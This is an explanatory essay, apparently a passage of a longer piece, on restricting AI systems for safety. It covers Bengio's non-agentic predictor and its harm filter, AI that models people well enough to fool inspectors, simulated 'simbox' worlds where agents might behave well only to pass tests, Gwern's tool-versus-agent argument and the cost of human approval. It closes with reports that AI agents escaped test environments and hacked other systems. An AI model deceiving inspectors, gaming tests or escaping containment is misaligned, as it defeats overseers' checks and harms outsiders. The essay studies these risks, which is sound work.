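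Bengio and colleagues admit that a user could turn such a system into an agent. If someone repeatedly asks how to reach a goal, follows the answer and reports what happened, the person and the predictor together behave like an agent. They propose using another copy of the system to block dangerous questions and answers, but say that laws will be needed as well as technical safeguards.

*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) stresses that even an honest forecast can change what it forecasts. Suppose the AI announces a 90 per cent chance of a battery shortage, so customers stock up and the chance becomes 90 per cent. If it had announced 10 per cent, nobody would have stocked up and the chance would have been 10 per cent. Both forecasts would be accurate, so accuracy alone can't settle which to give. The paper proposes reporting a set of values instead of picking one.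 Bengio and colleagues suggest asking what would happen if nobody saw the answer. This avoids the circularity, but a shopkeeper about to publish the forecast needs to know what will happen afterwards.

### What the safety proof covers

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) turns the proposal into a theorem. The theorem's main condition is that training never rewards the predictor for what happens after someone uses its predictions. The predictor learns from a fixed set of data, and later observations can only be added in another training run. This is a disadvantage for a battery project, because the predictor's training can't adjust after each test as a reinforcement learner's can.

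The theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, where all possible predictors are grouped by how closely they match the ideal answers. C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

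Those figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured either number. The researchers expect R to be tiny because the harms they have in mind require many coordinated errors. If a harmful plan needed 30 independent misjudgements, each with a 50% chance of occurring, the chance of all 30 would be 2⁻³⁰, or about one in a billion. But misjudgements often share a cause. A predictor that wrongly classed one solvent as harmless could make all 30 because of that one error. The researchers expect C to be small because nothing in the training rewards harm, which is plausible but has not been demonstrated.

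The predictor also works behind a filter, which compares the risk of giving an answer with the risk of staying silent. It withholds the answer if

log-odds(harm | answer) − log-odds(harm | silence) > α,

where the log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)) and α is a limit that people choose. With α = 1, the filter blocks an answer that raises the risk from 0.1 to 1 per cent, because the difference is about 2.3. However, it lets through an answer that raises the risk from 20 to 35 per cent, a difference of only 0.77, although this adds far more expected harm. Anyone who used the filter would have to set α with such cases in mind.

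Bengio and colleagues state that their theorem doesn't cover honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, people who misuse correct answers, agents that developers build around the predictor, or several predictors that interact. They also describe what the step that separates claims from facts must achieve, but don't provide a finished method for it. The proof therefore concerns hidden aims, while a battery maker has more reason to worry about an honest error in an unmeasured reaction rate and would need to measure the rate to correct it.

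### Keeping knowledge of people out

Another restriction limits what an AI knows rather than what it does. *Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and Garrabrant, 2019) gives several reasons to be wary of an AI that has learned to predict people's preferences and judgments. In one example, an AI designs a transport system for a new city. Its makers test it on invented cities, and its plans look sensible and come with good arguments. If the AI knows nothing about what people find convincing, a plan that looks good probably is good, but if it does know, the plan may merely look good.

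Suppose half of an AI's plans are good, and inspectors pass 95 per cent of the good ones and 10 per cent of the bad ones. Then

P(good | passed) = (0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.10) ≈ 0.90.

If the AI has learned what inspectors approve, so that 80 per cent of its bad plans pass, the figure drops to 0.54 and inspection is almost worthless. Inspectors can also cause a weaker version of this problem themselves. If they reject a plan, adjust the AI and try again often enough, a bad plan will eventually pass, even if the AI has no information about them.

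Programming mistakes also matter more when an AI knows about people. Accidentally swapping a plus and a minus in the goal of a puzzle-solving AI will make it bad at puzzles, but the same mistake in an AI that knows exactly what people value could make it work against them. Kumar and Garrabrant add that a system that models people accurately is only a small change away from one that manipulates them. In Hackenburg's later persuasion trial, for example, a model that predicted people's reactions became a means of persuading them as soon as the chatbot sent the replies the model scored highest.

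*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) discusses an AI confined to science, technology, engineering and mathematics. It would be safe because it would not think about people at all. Part of the reasoning is that a system that models agents is more likely to become an agent itself. Hubinger thinks such an AI could still cure major diseases and make more money than any other kind. Its developers might even gain enough of a lead to invest heavily in making other AI systems safe.

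The AI could not help with the work of making AI do what people intend, because that work requires thinking about people. Hubinger therefore worries that the AI's inventions would make powerful AI easier to build without making it safer. He suggests steering the AI towards technologies that might help, such as copying a human brain into software, but doubts that this would work.

AlphaFold comes close to a science-only AI. It learned from protein sequences and shapes rather than human opinions, and it was very useful. But GPT-5, which designed the protein mixtures, is a general language model trained on human writing. Developers who ruled out such models would have had to do without it, and nobody has yet shown that a model without that training could match it.

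### A battery for unknown users

An AI that designs batteries may not need to know much about people, because engineers can translate much of what people need into specifications. They can ask for a cell that weighs less than 50 grams, works from −20 to 60 °C and survives a fall of 1.5 metres. International shipping rules already do this for some safety worries by requiring lithium batteries to withstand several hours at 72 °C and a short circuit, among other tests.

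These requirements reveal something about the users, such as the climates they live in and how much they can comfortably carry. Kumar and Garrabrant note that even abstract puzzles contain traces of the people who set them. But a battery's requirements reveal little. Twenty requirements, each with a thousand possible values, contain at most 20 × log₂(1,000), or about 200 bits, far too few to work out how an inspector thinks.

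Requirements that nobody writes down cause more trouble. The AI will sacrifice anything that isn't on the list to improve something that is. It might design a cheap, light, long-lasting cell that smells of rotten eggs when it gets warm. Engineers would notice this in the first prototype and add a requirement about smell. But they might not notice a fault that annoys customers only after three years, and a science-only AI could not warn them about it.

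How well this works depends on the product. A drug designer needs to know human biology in detail but very little psychology, since doctors can report patients' nausea and pain as scores. A transport planner has to know where people want to go, how long they will wait and whether they feel safe at a dark stop. Kumar and Garrabrant concede that even their own example is hard to specify without modelling people.

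A science-only AI therefore looks feasible for parts and materials with measurable requirements, but much less feasible for products whose quality depends largely on how people respond to them. Even with the battery, somebody has to know about the parent who won't allow a phone under the pillow. The AI doesn't have to, because the engineers do. But if the engineers don't realise that she distrusts even safe batteries, the AI can't tell them.

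The AI's training data raises a separate problem, because it can teach the AI how to persuade people. The published battery papers contain reaction rates, but also researchers' hopes, excuses and attempts to impress reviewers. An AI that has read them all already knows a fair amount about persuading scientists. Kumar and Garrabrant think an AI trained in a computer-generated world would be much less likely to pick up such knowledge than one trained on human text and video. But an AI trained only in such a world would also lack the measurements in the papers, unless people first copied them into tables.

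### Worlds with magic in place of technology

A computer-generated world could also test an AI's character. In *LOVE in a simbox is all you need*, Cannell (2022) proposes raising AI agents in simulated societies to see whether they learn to care about others. A "simbox" is a simulation that isolates its agents from the outside world. The simplest could be a text adventure, and later ones might resemble large survival games. The agents would know only a historical or fantasy world with no concept of computers, so they would have little reason to suspect they were in a simulation.

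Magic would stand in for technology. Agents would have a practical reason to work out its rules, and designers could include spells that act like nuclear weapons or bring back the dead. At the end, the most powerful agent might have to choose between dying to revive everyone else and ruling alone forever. Human judges would score such choices but never show the agents the scores, so the agents could not learn to please the judges. The designers would also have to avoid religions that promise rewards after death for kindness, because a believer might be kind only for the reward.

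Cannell argues that developing an AI in simulated worlds would require little extra training. If developers need N training runs to find a good design, they can do all N in simulated worlds and then do one final run with real knowledge, for N + 1 in total. If N is 50, the final run adds 2 per cent.

If the proposal's test world has too little detail to reveal ours, the agents will learn little about people, and we won't find out much about how they would treat us. A fantasy village can show whether an agent shares food in a famine, but not whether it would read a user's private messages or what it would do with her bank password. Adding phones, companies and an internet would make the test more relevant, but would also give the agents the ideas they need to suspect that they are being tested. Their good behaviour would then be hard to interpret, because they might be behaving well only to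 pass.

Cannell chooses the information-poor world because he expects kindness to generalise. An agent that learns there to recognise others and increase their power to get what they want should do the same for people. Yet he also argues that training data largely determine what a mind becomes, and that Einstein, raised in a village in 400 BCE, would probably have been a farmer. If that is right, the kindness of an agent raised in the information-poor world is weak evidence that an agent with the same design would be kind if raised on the internet.

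Developers could partly escape the dilemma by making the worlds richer step by step. If agents behaved equally well in ten worlds, each closer to ours than the last, developers would have more reason to expect the same in the real one. But at some unknown point, the agents would begin to suspect they were being tested. Cannell also allows for a few human players early on, who could show how agents treat real people, but every conversation with them could reveal a little about the real world.

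Mastering the magic would show that an agent can investigate an unfamiliar system. But its discoveries would not help to design a battery because, as in any sealed simulator, they would be about rules that somebody made up. Developers would get a tested design for a mind, which would still have to learn chemistry from real data.

### The case for letting an AI choose

Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that restricted systems, such as "tool AIs" that only give information, will lose out to agents. One economic argument is that drivers would rather be taken to their destination than given directions. A person who approves every decision also slows the system down. By Amdahl's law, if an overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading system, speeding up the rest can at most double the system's speed. In chess, human partners once improved programs' play a great deal, but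 from about 2007 their mistakes increasingly decided games.

The other argument is that agents learn better because they can choose their data. Suppose a new electrolyte breaks down at some temperature between 0 and 100 °C, and each test shows only whether it survives a given temperature. An AI that always tests the middle of the remaining range needs ten tests to find the limit to within 0.1 °C, since 100/2¹⁰ ≈ 0.098. An AI that tests random temperatures would typically need about 2,000.

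Records from experts also rarely show what happens after the worst mistakes, because experts avoid making them. Gwern therefore thinks that a tool AI may be safe in that it doesn't act, but dangerous because it fails badly as soon as something unusual happens.

Gwern also offers what he calls a trivial proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always choose to only answer. This holds for performance if the agent has enough data to learn when not to act. But the proof doesn't account for the damage an agent can do while learning, which is the reason for restricting it.

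Many of Gwern's examples also need no contact with the world. They concern which part of a picture a network examines, which training examples it uses, or how long it computes. AlphaGo surpassed its human teachers by playing against itself inside a computer. Developers can let a sealed AI make all these choices. The argument for access is strongest when the missing data exist only in the outside world, as with the electrolyte, but even then a person could run the ten tests the AI picks.

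Access to people is harder to replace. An AI tutor has to see which explanations confuse a pupil, and a battery company has to find out why a parent is worried about its product. An AI that only reads could learn what parents have written about battery fires, but if it could ask this parent, it might learn that a phone once burned her hand. Simulated customers are a poor substitute, especially if they never get annoyed. But talking to a real customer also lets the AI influence her, and testing different approaches on her is an experiment that needs her consent.

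### What a day's approval costs

How much human approval slows research depends on how the work is organised. Suppose each experiment takes two days and each approval takes one. A laboratory that waits for approval before each of 20 experiments needs 20 × 3 = 60 days, compared with 40 days without approvals. If a reviewer approves the next experiment while the current one is running, only the first approval causes a delay, and the series takes 1 + 20 × 2 = 41 days, with every experiment still reviewed. The same works for batches. If each experiment is a plate with hundreds of mixtures, the reviewer can approve the next plate while robots work on the current one.

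This requires the laboratory to know the next experiment before it has the last result. In the search for the electrolyte's limit, each result determines the next temperature. The laboratory can reduce the number of rounds by testing several temperatures at once:

| Tests per round | Rounds | Tests in total | Days without approval | Days with approval before each round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
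| 9 | 3 | 27 | 6 | 9 |
| 999 | 1 | 999 | 2 | 3 |

With nine evenly spaced tests, each round cuts the range to a tenth. Compared with running one test per round, this takes 17 more tests but saves 21 days when every round needs approval. A supervised AI that chooses tests in batches can therefore be faster than an unsupervised one that chooses them one at a time.

The reviewer could also approve follow-up tests in advance. Each single test has two possible next temperatures, one if the electrolyte survives and another if it breaks down. If the reviewer approves both while the current test is running, the search requires 19 decisions instead of 10 but takes 21 days instead of 30.

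Working ahead doesn't help when a result is a surprise. If the electrolyte turns blue and gives off an unknown gas, nobody has approved the obvious next experiment, and the reviewer needs to know about the gas before deciding whether that experiment is safe, so the laboratory must wait the full day. This will happen most often in new areas of research, where experiments are also most valuable.

An AI that needs approval for each experiment also doesn't help much when experiments are quick. If each takes an hour and a reviewer can approve only one a day, 20 experiments take 20 days and an hour instead of 20 hours. Reviewers could approve a whole class at once, such as any mixture of 40 listed ingredients below 60 °C. But 40 ingredients make 780 pairs and 9,880 groups of three, and the reviewer has to be confident that none of them is dangerous. Reviewers can also become careless. Gwern warns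 that the more people trust such a system, the less they check its answers before acting on them.

Restricting an AI's contact with the world would slow laboratory work only modestly at its present pace. GPT-5's protein project had six rounds in six months, so waiting a day for approval before each round would have added less than a week. The same delay would be ruinous in high-speed trading or in software research whose experiments take minutes.

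### Access in late 2026

Personal agents have moved towards the top of the ladder. On 2 December 2026 OpenAI opened its agents, Dots, to subscribers who pay $20 a month, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse...* (2026). Dots can browse the web, send email and buy things on their own initiative, through the accounts a user connects. By late October more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts for Meta's rival agent, Muse, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026).

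This fits Gwern's economic argument well. Users are giving these agents access for convenience, not because anyone has shown the agents need it to advance science. The main check, the user's own review, is also weaker than in a laboratory. A user who has to approve every email may as well write it herself, so she has a reason to stop checking, and she is usually not an expert in what could go wrong.

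Regulators are also starting to look at what AI systems can access during testing. The European Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as December, Reuters reported on 4 December 2026, citing Bloomberg. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Since August the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale, and fine their providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026).

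Those powers may not apply here. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026) notes that some lawyers think a research exemption puts such tests outside the law. If they are right, the law could cover a model once customers use it but not while its makers are testing it, although the model can harm outsiders in both cases.
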